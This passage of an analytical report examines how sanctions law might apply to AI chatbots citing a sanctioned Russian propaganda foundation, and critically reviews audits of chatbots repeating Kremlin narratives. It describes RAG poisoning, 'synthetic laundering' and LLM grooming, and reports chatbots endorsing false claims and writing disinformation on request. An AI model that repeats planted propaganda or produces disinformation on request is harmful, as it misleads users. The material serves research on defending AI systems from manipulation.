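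Whether an American company could legally buy the foundation's existing archive is less clear. The statute protects commercial imports, and in *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003) a federal appeals court held that the exemption covered exclusive rights to Iranian films. The company could argue that the exemption also covers a single payment for finished articles. That argument would be risky because the money would go to a blocked party, not just to someone in an embargoed country, and a bank might refuse the transfer anyway. EU law forbids the same payment outright.

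The Berman Amendment restricts only the president, so Congress can pass a new law that goes further. Congress did this with TikTok in 2024, after attempts to restrict the app under the 1977 act had failed, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

### The First Amendment and Section 230

A law against citing the foundation would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The foundation could not rely on that protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American readers, however, have a First Amendment right to receive foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, even though the law only delayed the mail.

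The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress ban expert advice and training for foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful activities. But the ban applied only to work coordinated with or directed by a group, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently in the group's favour. A chatbot that finds the foundation's article through a web search isn't coordinating with anyone. The TikTok ruling of 2025 gives the government limited help, since the Court relied on the risk that China could collect Americans' data and did not endorse a ban on particular content.

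A chatbot's answer is less certain to count as the company's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. Even if other courts agreed with her, users would still have their own right to receive information, as in *Lamont*.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why people cannot usually sue a search engine over a defamatory page in its results. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

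Links and copied passages come from someone else, so there is a good argument that Section 230 covers them. The argument is weaker for sentences that the model writes. The company could argue that the model only condenses what other people have published, but the model picks the words and may add a claim found in none of its sources. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that they did not intend it to protect generative AI. Their view does not bind judges, and the question appears to remain open in the higher courts.

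Section 230 does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law, so it would be no defence against a prosecution for wilfully breaking sanctions. It might help a company fight a civil penalty for showing a link, but the Berman Amendment would probably already rule out that penalty. Section 230 matters more for defamation than for sanctions, for example if a politician sued because a chatbot had falsely accused them, citing the foundation.

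### Britain's list

Britain does not appear to have sanctioned the foundation either. Base searched in April 2026 and found it on no British list. It is also missing from *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, a government policy paper updated on 11 May that describes the propaganda bodies Britain has targeted, and from the British listings of 11 May and 13 July. *The UK Sanctions List* (2020), from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), shows several changes since then, most recently on 12 November, so the foundation could have been added later.

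The omission is a little surprising, because Britain has sanctioned several organisations close to the foundation, including the Social Design Agency in October 2024 and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in December 2025. The UK government accuses the centre of coordinating support for Storm-1516, whose stories the foundation amplifies.

### The duty on internet services

Britain's "internet services sanctions" restrict access to online content and are separate from its asset freeze. The government added them to the Russia sanctions regulations in April 2022 and first used them against the companies behind RT and Sputnik. According to the summary in FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) of 13 July, social media services, internet access services and app stores "must take reasonable steps to prevent users in the UK from accessing" content, websites or apps that a listed party provides. That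 notice applied the sanctions to ten people associated with Rybar, a Russian media company. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duty and can impose fines.

The British government chooses whether to apply internet services sanctions to those it lists. On 11 May it listed 85 people and organisations, all named in the BVI Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Circular No. 35 of 2026* (2026). It applied internet services sanctions to 56 of them, the same number as the "interference actors" in its policy paper. The other 29, many of them children's camps and youth organisations, received an asset freeze without the internet measure. If Britain listed the foundation, it would probably apply both.

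The British duty covers named types of service, and a chatbot fits them poorly. A chatbot company does not connect its users to the internet. It might operate an app store if it offers a catalogue of other companies' apps, but the duty would then apply to those apps and not to the chatbot's answers. A social media service lets people see what other users have posted, whereas an ordinary chatbot shows one person an answer that a model has written. The duty also does not mention search engines. The European Commission interpreted the EU's broadly worded ban as covering search results, but a British official would find it harder to extend a list of named services in this way.

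A chatbot built into a social network is a closer case. Grok, made by xAI, can reply publicly to posts on X. If the foundation were under internet services sanctions, X would have to take reasonable steps to hide the foundation's own posts from British users. Grok's replies would be different, because the foundation does not write or post them. But if a reply reproduced most of an article by the foundation, Ofcom might argue that users were seeing the foundation's content.

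This leaves a gap that may not have been foreseen in 2022. A British internet provider can block a listed party's website, so links to it fail. But a chatbot fetches pages through its company's servers, often in another country, and sends the user a summary. The user can learn what the blocked article alleged without opening it, and the internet provider cannot read the encrypted answer. The Online Safety Act, a separate law on harmful content, may cover some of these services, but that does not make them one of the three types of service in the sanctions rules.

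The government also has to keep track of new websites. The news sites Euromore and Golos stopped regular operations after Britain listed them in December 2025. By May 2026 the UK government had identified Euroview and Govorit as their replacements and listed those too, this time with internet services sanctions. In the months between, an AI company that excluded only the original sites' addresses would have missed the new ones.

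The British asset freeze would give much the same results as the EU's, because British law defines economic resources in almost the same words. Ignorance is a weaker defence in Britain, where the Treasury office that enforces the freeze has been able since 2022 to fine a company without proving that the company knew or suspected anything.

### The three systems compared

Only the EU column in the table describes rules that now apply to the foundation. The American column describes the rules that would apply if OFAC listed it, and the British column those that would apply if Britain listed it for both an asset freeze and internet services sanctions. An asterisk marks a point that no court or regulator appears to have decided for AI companies.

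| Act | EU, asset freeze in force | United States, if listed | Britain, if listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the foundation's public pages | Allowed if the company pays nothing* | Probably exempt* | Allowed if the company pays nothing* |
| Repeating a claim without a link | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in an ordinary chatbot* |
| Linking to the foundation's site | Probably allowed* | Probably exempt* | Probably allowed* |
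| Citing a third-party copy | Probably allowed* | Probably exempt* | Probably allowed; less certain for long extracts on social media* |
| Paying the foundation or selling it a service | Payments forbidden; sales very probably forbidden* | Forbidden, with a possible exception for buying finished articles* | Payments forbidden; sales very probably forbidden* |

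## Chatbot audits before July 2026 and the first questions about sanctioned sources

The foundation appeared in chatbot answers at least two years before Demos published its test in July 2026. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots a fixed set of questions and grade the answers. Researchers first checked mainly for false claims, and only later asked whether a chatbot in Europe should cite sanctioned organisations at all.

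### NewsGuard's audits of 2024 and 2025

NewsGuard published its first audit in June 2024, though it later gave the date as July. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes how analysts tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from John Mark Dougan's fake local news sites. For each story, they gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and an instruction to produce disinformation.

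NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated false claims in 31.75 per cent of the 570 answers, or 181. Of these, 152 stated the claim as fact and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Counting only the 152, the rate is about 27 per cent. The chatbots debunked the claim in another 245 answers and gave no real reply in 144.

A third of the prompts asked for disinformation outright. One told the chatbot that it worked for a local news site and asked it to write a headline and summary about an invented whistleblower, and eight of the ten chatbots complied. This is a weakness, but it is different from misinforming someone who asks a sincere question. NewsGuard combined all three kinds of prompt in its headline rate, so the rate does not show how often a neutral question got a false answer.

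One of the ten chatbots, which NewsGuard did not name, relied on the foundation when asked about a supposed Nazi-inspired forced fertilisation programme in Ukraine. It described the foundation's report as "a months-long investigation" that had verified the programme's existence. The EU did not sanction the foundation until 13 months later.

In March 2025 NewsGuard used the same method on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, which republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The ten chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55 per cent of 450 answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no real reply in the rest, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). This time NewsGuard did not separate plain repetitions from those with a caveat. It also counted 56 answers that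 linked to Pravda articles. Some chatbots listed such articles as sources even while debunking the claim. AI companies have since replaced the models in both audits.

### Banned outlets and their copies

The legal question came up soon after OpenAI added a search feature to ChatGPT in late 2024. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* (2024), an investigation by a European non-profit that studies algorithms, found that the feature summarised Russian state media banned in the EU and linked European users to it. Bing and Google had safeguards against such links, and Google had been removing them since the European Commission's letter of 2022. ChatGPT also sometimes credited Kremlin outlets with other organisations' reporting.

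Filtering out the banned outlets' own addresses would have solved only part of the problem. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The investigators suggested these links might offer a way round the restrictions on RT and Sputnik. In a short test, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity all directed users to the network without a warning. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the two investigations.

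The foundation appeared again in September 2025, two months after the EU had frozen its assets. For *Experiment*, journalists at Re:Baltica, a Latvian investigative centre, put four questions based on Kremlin narratives to the free versions of five chatbots, in Latvian and Russian. When they asked in Latvian how the Baltic states treat local Russians, ChatGPT listed among its sources an article from the foundation's site that alleged "large-scale political repression" of Russian speakers. ChatGPT did not repeat the allegation in its answer. The journalists noted that the foundation was on the EU's sanctions list.

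In reply to another question, ChatGPT listed an article from Sputnik. The journalists reasonably treated both as Kremlin sources, but only Sputnik is under a broadcasting ban.

Grok cited 25 propaganda sources, the most of any chatbot tested, mostly in answers to questions in Russian. Gemini cited none. When the journalists asked ChatGPT why it had listed such pages, it replied that its search tool sometimes displays pages it has not used for the answer. This may be true, but a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence. The test used four questions, so it can show that such citations happen but not how often, and the companies have since replaced the models.

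### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study

Sanctioned sources were a main subject of Maristany de las Casas's October 2025 study for ISD. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects: NATO, peace talks, Ukraine's military recruitment, Ukrainian refugees and war crimes. For each subject they wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a point of view, and a "malicious" one that demanded evidence for it. They put all 15 questions to each chatbot in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which produced 300 answers. They used new accounts and asked the Spanish, French, German and Italian questions through connections in Spain, France, Germany and Italy, so that most of the questions seemed to come from inside the EU.

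Almost 18 per cent of the answers cited at least one source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11 per cent for neutral questions, 18 per cent for biased ones and 24 per cent for malicious ones. There were 100 answers to each kind of question.

ISD attributes the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the opinion in a question. But the questions differed in more than their slant. The neutral question about refugees asked how European states support them. In the malicious version, a supposed journalist asked for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks or assassinations. Because reputable outlets have published far less on that subject and the question explicitly asks for sources, a search tool with no tendency to agree with the user might still return more Russian pages. The 11 per cent is more informative because it comes from questions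 that an ordinary reader might ask.

ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited about the same number for both kinds of question. It also linked to posts on X by RT journalists and pro-Russian influencers, though ISD left the influencers out of its count. Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes refused to answer, but it did not always link to its sources, so its count may be too low. The figures for individual subjects are based on very few answers. Grok's rate of 40 per cent on military recruitment, for example, represents six answers out of 15.

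DeepSeek cited the foundation and also linked to VT Foreign Policy, which reprints the foundation's work. Two of DeepSeek's answers contained four Russian state-affiliated sources each. ISD does not say how many times DeepSeek cited the foundation, but the number must be small because DeepSeek gave only 13 citations of this kind in total.

ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's copy of an English-language RT article in reply to Italian, Spanish and German questions about Ukrainian war crimes. The copy appeared next to verified sources, which made it look more trustworthy.

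ISD's 18 per cent figure covers citations of official state channels, such as a Russian foreign ministry report cited by Gemini, outlets like RT, and covert sites linked to intelligence agencies. Many of these sources are under EU sanctions, but ISD does not give a separate figure for them or break them down by type of sanction, so the 18 per cent is not a count of possible sanctions breaches. ISD also counted citations whether or not the answer endorsed them.

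Maristany de las Casas told WIRED that the results raised the question of how chatbots should handle sources under EU sanctions. The study recommended that companies either exclude Russian state-attributed sources or label them and explain who is behind them. In an interview excerpt in ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* (2025), Maristany de las Casas emphasized providing context about sources, including why the EU had sanctioned them, rather than only removing them.

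This advice suits the foundation better than RT, because a label would help readers judge a foundation article but probably would not make it lawful to link to a banned outlet.

### OpenAI's reply

Google and DeepSeek did not comment on the study. OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters told WIRED the company takes steps to stop people using ChatGPT to spread false or misleading information, including content linked to state-backed actors. According to Firstpost's *Is Russia feeding ChatGPT, Gemini chatbots on Ukraine war?* (2025), OpenAI also said the study concerned ChatGPT's search results, not the underlying model. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* reports a weaker version of this statement, that search results explained part of the problem.

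The distinction is technically sound, and ISD itself said it had too little data to tell whether anyone was manipulating the models on a large scale.

But it doesn't help OpenAI much on sanctions, because the links that a broadcasting ban would probably cover come from search. OpenAI also decides when ChatGPT searches and which results it displays. The company could exclude a web address much faster than it could retrain a model. OpenAI and the other three companies have since replaced the models that ISD tested.

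### A much lower estimate

Twelve days before ISD published its study, the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* published a more reassuring audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site.

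The researchers tested whether Russia was succeeding at "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it. They reasoned that if it were, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only when they asked about narrow claims, such as that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and never when they asked about well-covered matters, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The researchers blamed data voids, because few reliable outlets had written about the narrow claims.

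ISD's results fit this explanation. Its questions were mostly about broad subjects, and it found only two Pravda links in 300 answers.

The sample is limited, though, because each chatbot answered the same 13 questions eight times. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links, all in reply to four questions. One more question like those four could have added eight links and raised the rate from 8 to about 9 per cent. The links are also little evidence of what the chatbots were trained on. Neither Britain nor Switzerland is in the EU, so the results cannot show whether the companies filter banned outlets for EU users.

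Manipulation and data voids can also go together. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* accepts that a campaign could target data voids deliberately, but argues that the Pravda network does not seem to, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That argument is less convincing for the foundation, which publishes its own accusations and can create data voids that way.

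In the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, the chatbot identified Pravda as a disinformation outlet only once. In ten of them, it presented Pravda's version as one side of conflicting reports.

The companies have since moved their chatbots to newer models, although Nilsson-Julien names Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the models in the Demos study. In the 2025 audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers, the highest rate of the four, and never linked to Pravda. Newer models are not always better. In a small side test, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10 per cent of its answers and the older Grok-2 in none.

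### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, June 2024 | 19 false claims, each put in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a disclaimer | 31.75% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | The same | Linking to a Pravda article with a false claim | 12% |
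| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | The same | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on five subjects | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |

The two audits that checked for Pravda links reported fairly similar figures, 12 and 8 per cent. Their figures for how often chatbots repeat false claims differ much more.

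Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. This is partly fair, because NewsGuard counted a claim repeated with a caveat as misinformation, but it put refutations in a separate category. In its 2024 audit, answers with disclaimers added only five percentage points to the misinformation rate. If the proportion was similar in 2025, grading explains little of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent.

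The questions probably explain more of the difference between the two audits' results. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, which encourages them to check the claim. The team also left out requests to write propaganda. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including some from smaller companies, while Alyukov and colleagues tested four.

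Outsiders can check the lower figure more easily because the researchers published all their questions and data. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, and its sales to AI companies give it a commercial interest in the problem. None of the audits used a representative sample of what people ask chatbots, so their rates cannot show how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda.

### A test without web search

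In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language reported a test of 60 models without access to web search. It asked them 75 questions in three languages about 14 propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* One of Anthropic's Claude models graded the answers, and disinformation experts validated its grading. Anthropic's models came top, which may be deserved, but using a grader from the same company is not ideal.

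Loaded questions nearly doubled the likelihood of propaganda-style answers in some cases, according to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report. Cheaper and open models did noticeably worse in Russian. The ranking of models is already dated because developers have replaced the leading ones.

All four of Mistral's models scored below 40 per cent. Desmarais (2026), in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda*, adds that at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT or Sputnik. Because the models could not search the web, these references must have come from training or the question. An exclusion list that only blocks pages during a search would not have removed them.

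## The Demos test of July 2026 and the objections to it

Earlier audits came across the foundation by accident, in occasional answers, but Demos tested for it deliberately. At the end of July 2026 Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study built around the foundation's own stories. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *GEO for Geopolitics*, they call RAG poisoning a growing threat and write that such techniques are "already influencing the outputs of leading AI services". Their numbers are good evidence that all five models they tested sometimes vouched for the foundation, but much weaker evidence about why.

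### Fifty allegations and five models

The researchers drew 50 allegations, which they call narratives, from ten of the foundation's articles. They used these to write prompts in English, German and French, which they gave to models from five companies. Nilsson-Julien names four of the models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mistral Small 3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.20. The fifth was an Anthropic model that she does not specify.

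Miller told her that the chosen claims were "lurid" and had no place in mainstream discourse. Lurid claims are easier to grade, because a grader does not need a view on NATO or the peace talks to see that a model should not endorse a story about soldiers' corpses in meat products. But the results may not apply to the foundation's milder claims, such as its complaints about corrupt courts. A model might handle those better, because more reliable reporting exists, or worse, because they sound plausible.

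Fifty narratives, three languages and five models make 750 combinations. Miller reports 3,000 answers, or four for each combination, but neither he nor Nilsson-Julien explains why there are four. The team may have written four versions of each question, much as NewsGuard writes three, and the answers would then show how much the wording matters. Or it may have asked each question four times, since a model's answer can change from one attempt to the next. In that case, the repeats would show only how consistent each model is, and the study would rest on far fewer distinct questions than the total suggests.

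### The results in numbers

The published results put the answers in three groups. The counts below apply the published percentages to the 3,000 answers.

| What the answer did | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Served the foundation's aims, by endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% | 498 |
| Addressed the topic without flagging the source | 30.9% | 927 |
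| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | about 52% | about 1,560 |

The shares add up to 99.5 per cent, and rounding probably accounts for the missing 15 answers. If every answer fell into one of the groups, 1,575 answers (52.5 per cent) rejected the claim.

In some of the 498 answers, the model actively endorsed the allegation. In others, it repeated the claim uncritically and presented the foundation's reporting as one side of a legitimate debate. Both mislead the user, but the second is a milder failure. The published figures do not separate the two, so 16.6 per cent is not the rate at which models asserted that a false story was true.

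The 927 answers are harder to interpret because accounts of them differ. Nilsson-Julien writes that the answers addressed the underlying topic and left users unaware that a sanctioned organisation was the source. Miller writes that they engaged with the foundation's claims without flagging the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. If all 927 drew on the foundation's pages, failing to flag the source is a serious omission. But a model could answer a question about cryptocurrency by describing Ukraine's mining laws and the damage to its power stations without using the foundation's material, and would then have no sanctioned source to flag. Anyone who adds the two groups together and concludes that nearly half of the answers failed is assuming that Demos excluded such answers.

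All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once, according to Nilsson-Julien. Neither she nor Miller breaks the results down by company or language, so the 498 answers might be spread evenly, at about 100 per model, or come mostly from one or two weak models.

The sample size also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 3,000 answers were independent, the 16.6 per cent would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. But there were presumably 60 answers about each narrative, and a model that fails on a narrative in English may well fail on it in German. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per narrative and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* at 60 and *ρ* at 0.2, which is only a guess, the divisor is 12.8. The 3,000 answers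 then carry about as much information as 234 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly five points. In the extreme case, the whole 16.6 per cent could have come from eight or nine narratives on which every model failed every time.

Scale is also the main complaint in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that previous work overstated the problem by relying on few models and questions. Demos collected many more answers than earlier audits, the largest of which had 570, but it still used a narrow range of models and source articles.

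### The answer about cryptocurrency mining

One of the foundation's stories is that senior Ukrainian officials caused the country's electricity shortage by running a large cryptocurrency mining network at state power stations. When Demos asked about it, Mistral Small 3.2 supported the story and cited what it described as a months-long investigation by the foundation. It linked "the critical state of Ukraine's energy system" to the activities of officials close to President Zelensky.

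The model named the foundation as its source, so a suspicious user could have looked it up. For other users, the name probably made the story more convincing, because it sounds like that of a human rights group, and a months-long investigation sounds like journalism. That description of the investigation may well be the foundation's own. In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, another chatbot used the same words about a different foundation story, on forced fertilisation. Both chatbots seem to have treated the foundation's promotional description of its work as evidence that the work was sound.

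An answer to the same question could have fallen into either of the other groups. If the model had written about energy and mining in general, without mentioning who was behind the accusation, its answer might have been counted among the 927. If it had replied that there was no good evidence for the story, Demos would have counted the answer as a rejection. A rejection can still link to the foundation's site, so the 52 per cent may include answers that link to sanctioned sources.

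Mistral probably did not breach EU sanctions with this answer, because it gave the foundation no money or other asset.

### 437 links and "synthetic laundering"

According to Miller, the models cited the foundation's content through 437 unique links to a network of sites that reinforce one another. The Demos report calls this technique synthetic laundering, which means making one source look like many.

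Storm-1516's paid placements in newspapers hide a story's origin from human readers. Synthetic laundering exploits the software that gathers pages for an AI system. That software may give the model several copies of the same story that look like independent reports.

The count of unique links does not show how many answers contained them, because a link that appears in 50 answers counts once and a single answer may contain several links. The foundation publishes in four languages, so the ten articles can have at most about 40 addresses on its own site. Unless Demos counted trivial variants of the same address, nearly 400 of the links must have led elsewhere, either to other articles by the foundation or to versions of its stories on other sites.

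Miller gives only the total number of links, without the proportions that would show how many a company could remove by putting the foundation's own address on an exclusion list.

The links also don't show that the number of copies made any model more likely to repeat a story. A model may cite five versions of a story that it would have repeated after finding only one. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question with one copy in the search results and then with several. Not every copy is part of a plan, either. The contributor to VT Foreign Policy who bases articles on the foundation's reports may simply agree with them, though his articles would mislead a search tool just as much as planted ones.

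### Who wrote the questions

The most detailed criticism of the study is flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scornful blog post. It accepts the basic count, that a chatbot asked leading questions about invented stories will play along about one time in six, but objects to what Demos concluded from it.

One complaint is that the researchers wrote every question themselves. Nearly all auditors do this, and it is harmless if the questions are fair. "Is there evidence that Ukrainian officials mine cryptocurrency at state power stations?" leaves open whether the claim is true, whereas "Why do Ukrainian officials mine cryptocurrency at state power stations?" assumes that it is. ISD's 2025 study suggested how much phrasing can matter. flyingpenguin calls the Demos prompts leading, but Nilsson-Julien says only that they were based on the foundation's narratives, which is not enough to tell whether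 they were leading.

The 16.6 per cent is an estimate of how often chatbots give such answers when somebody asks about one of the foundation's stories. Even neutral wording would not have shown how often the public sees these answers, because every question in the test was about one of those stories, and very few people ask chatbots about human flesh in Ukrainian meat. The estimate is still useful because people paste rumours into chatbots to check them, and someone who has just watched a fabricated video might well ask a question of this kind, possibly a leading one.

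The post also notes that NewsGuard got the same rate, 16.6 per cent, when it tested chatbots in May 2025 on false claims about Australia's election, using innocent, leading and malign questions. The blogger suspects that the design of such tests produces the number. But NewsGuard's audits of June 2024 and March 2025 used the same three styles of question and found rates about twice as high, so the design does not explain why the two studies agree to a decimal place, and chance is a better explanation.

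The blogger cites the 2025 audit by Alyukov and colleagues as an example of what Demos should have done, and these researchers did take more care than Demos to distinguish between explanations. But the blogger makes their findings sound more comforting than they were by writing that links to junk sites usually came with warnings, when such warnings were very rare.

### Memory or search

More seriously, the study does not seem to establish how the foundation's claims got into the answers. As Miller defines it, RAG poisoning acts on the live web and does not alter the model itself. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to know that the system searched, that the search returned the planted pages, and that the answer would have been different without them. flyingpenguin argues that the stories might just as well have come from the models' training data, and that Demos never checked.

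Nilsson-Julien does not mention whether the models could search the web. The tester decides this when using a model through an API. Mistral Small 3.2, which anyone can download, contains no search engine, so it could have searched only if someone had connected it to one.

The 437 links suggest that at least some of the models searched the web. A model without a search tool can write web addresses from memory, but it often gets them slightly wrong or invents them, so memory alone would not easily explain hundreds of working links to obscure pages. Miller's description of the network implies that the pages exist, though he does not say whether the team opened each link or what share of the answers contained one.

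Individual answers, including the one about cryptocurrency, could plausibly have come from the model's training data. Mistral's models did poorly in the Institute of the Estonian Language's test, which allowed no web search, so a Mistral model can evidently repeat Russian propaganda without searching the web. The question can also supply the allegation, which a model that accepts it then elaborates. In that case, the model could hardly name the foundation unless the name was in the question or its training data.

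Demos could have separated these explanations by asking every question twice, with search off and then on. If Mistral Small 3.2 repeated the cryptocurrency story both times, search was not needed to explain it. If it did so only with search on, the story probably came from the web, and a log of the retrieved pages would show which ones. Demos could also have asked about stories that the foundation published after the model's training ended, since those could not be in its training data. A fuller test would compare the foundation's site with other fringe websites that nobody suspects of targeting AI systems. If the models relied on those sites equally often, the foundation's supposed technical skill would not explain the results.

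Companies need to know whether a chatbot got a story from search or from training, because an exclusion list works only on search results. If the model learned the story in training, the list will remove the link, but the chatbot will still repeat the story without any sign of where it came from.

### An ordinary page setting

Demos bases its case for deliberate targeting partly on how the foundation's pages are built. Miller reports that 98 per cent of the pages his team audited allowed AI crawlers "unlimited text extraction". A researcher on the project told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with "hundreds of little technical details" that make them visible to AI systems when they should not be.

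The 98 per cent appears to refer to the line "max-snippet:-1" in the hidden part of a web page. Google introduced this setting in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It sets how much of the page's text a search engine may show beneath a link, and a value of −1 means there is no limit. Google also applies the limit to the text that its AI search features can use. But the setting does not control whether crawlers can access the page, which site owners manage mainly with a separate file called robots.txt.

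According to flyingpenguin, the Demos report treats the setting as a strong signal of deliberate targeting, but a standard plugin for WordPress, the popular website software, adds it automatically. The post points out that the same line is in the code of Demos's page for the report and of the Euronews article that launched it.

Other pages from the same organisations support this. The line is in the code of Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), a research page from August, and of Demos' *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*, a job advertisement with no plausible reason to deceive a language model. It is also in Euronews' *Des chatbots d'IA reprennent une propagande russe issue d'un média sanctionné* (2026), the French version of the launch article, and in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* from ISD, an institute that studies disinformation. Euronews limits video previews to five seconds, whereas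 Demos and ISD set no limit, so someone at Euronews probably chose the values deliberately. News publishers want search engines to display their work. The page that carries Greene and Shapiro's article has no snippet setting, but the effect is much the same because Google then chooses the length.

The setting would be evidence of targeting only if it were more common on pages meant for machines than on other comparable pages. Miller's summary does not include that comparison. A figure of 98 per cent is unremarkable, since a plugin applies the same line to nearly every page of a site. The critics are right on this point, and the figure should carry almost no weight.

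Miller's other evidence is somewhat better. Besides the statistics and the confident tone, he reports chains of fabricated sources. These point to deceit, but they don't show whether the foundation meant to deceive software or people.

### How "frontier" the models were

Miller calls the five models "frontier" models, a term that usually means the most capable systems of the day. Three of the four named models have "Mini", "Small" or "Flash" in their names, words companies use for their cheaper and faster versions. Grok 4.20 fits the term better. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4.1 Mini by the time it replied to Nilsson-Julien.

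The choice probably raised the failure rate, since cheaper models did worse in the Estonian institute's test. This is not certain, because one newer model in the earlier audits did worse than its predecessor. All these companies have since released newer models, which the Demos figures do not cover.

Small models are still worth testing, because developers who need thousands of cheap answers a day, for a customer service tool or a news summariser, often choose them. Demos could have presented its results as a warning about such products. Miller has also raised a concern about AI companion apps, because people talk to them for long periods, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian account of The Observer's report on the study. This concern may be sensible, but the published results contain no figures for such apps.

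Demos does not appear to have answered its critics in public. *Information Warfare*, a page on Miller's website (carlmiller.co) last updated on 27 October 2026, repeats the phrase "five frontier AI models" and does not address the objections.

### The Social Design Agency leak

Leaked documents provide better evidence than the study that Russian propagandists want to influence chatbots. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents from the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor, which show that it planned to influence AI systems. The imitation German Wikipedia described in the documents that The Insider obtained fits such a plan. These leaks make it hard to dismiss the idea as an invention of Western researchers.

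The leaks are evidence about the agency, though, and the foundation is a different organisation. The known connection between them is that one of the agency's progress reports came with updates on a foundation story. That is a weak link, and it doesn't show that the agency designed the foundation's website or that the foundation had a similar plan. A contractor's plan also doesn't prove that the plan worked.

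There is a closer link through John Mark Dougan, who has spoken openly of changing AI worldwide. The foundation publishes some of its "investigations" on his CopyCop sites, so at least one of its distributors wants to reach language models. It is reasonable to suspect that the foundation's managers know this and approve, but the public evidence does not establish it.

Miller also cites a forecast that the GEO industry will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion in 2034, roughly 37 per cent a year. If it grows even half that much, a hostile state will find it easier to hire people with these skills. The forecast does not show whether the foundation has hired anyone.

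flyingpenguin worries that a British report announcing the success of Russian propaganda serves as an advertisement for the people who sell it, and notes that Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, cites Western research as proof that her channel works. The Social Design Agency did report the false story about Armenia's prime minister to its client as a success, so the risk is real. It is a good reason to give the 52 per cent of answers that rejected the foundation's claims the same prominence as the 16.6 per cent that helped it.

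The Council listed the foundation for manipulating information, so the asset freeze applies whether the foundation wrote for people or for AI. Its intended audience matters more for predicting what it might do next, and archived copies of its website might help to identify that audience. The foundation dates from March 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the earliest pages already had the same settings, statistics and invented sources, the foundation did not adopt them for chatbots. Demos's explanation would be much more convincing if those features first appeared in 2024 or 2025.

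## How AI companies and politicians replied

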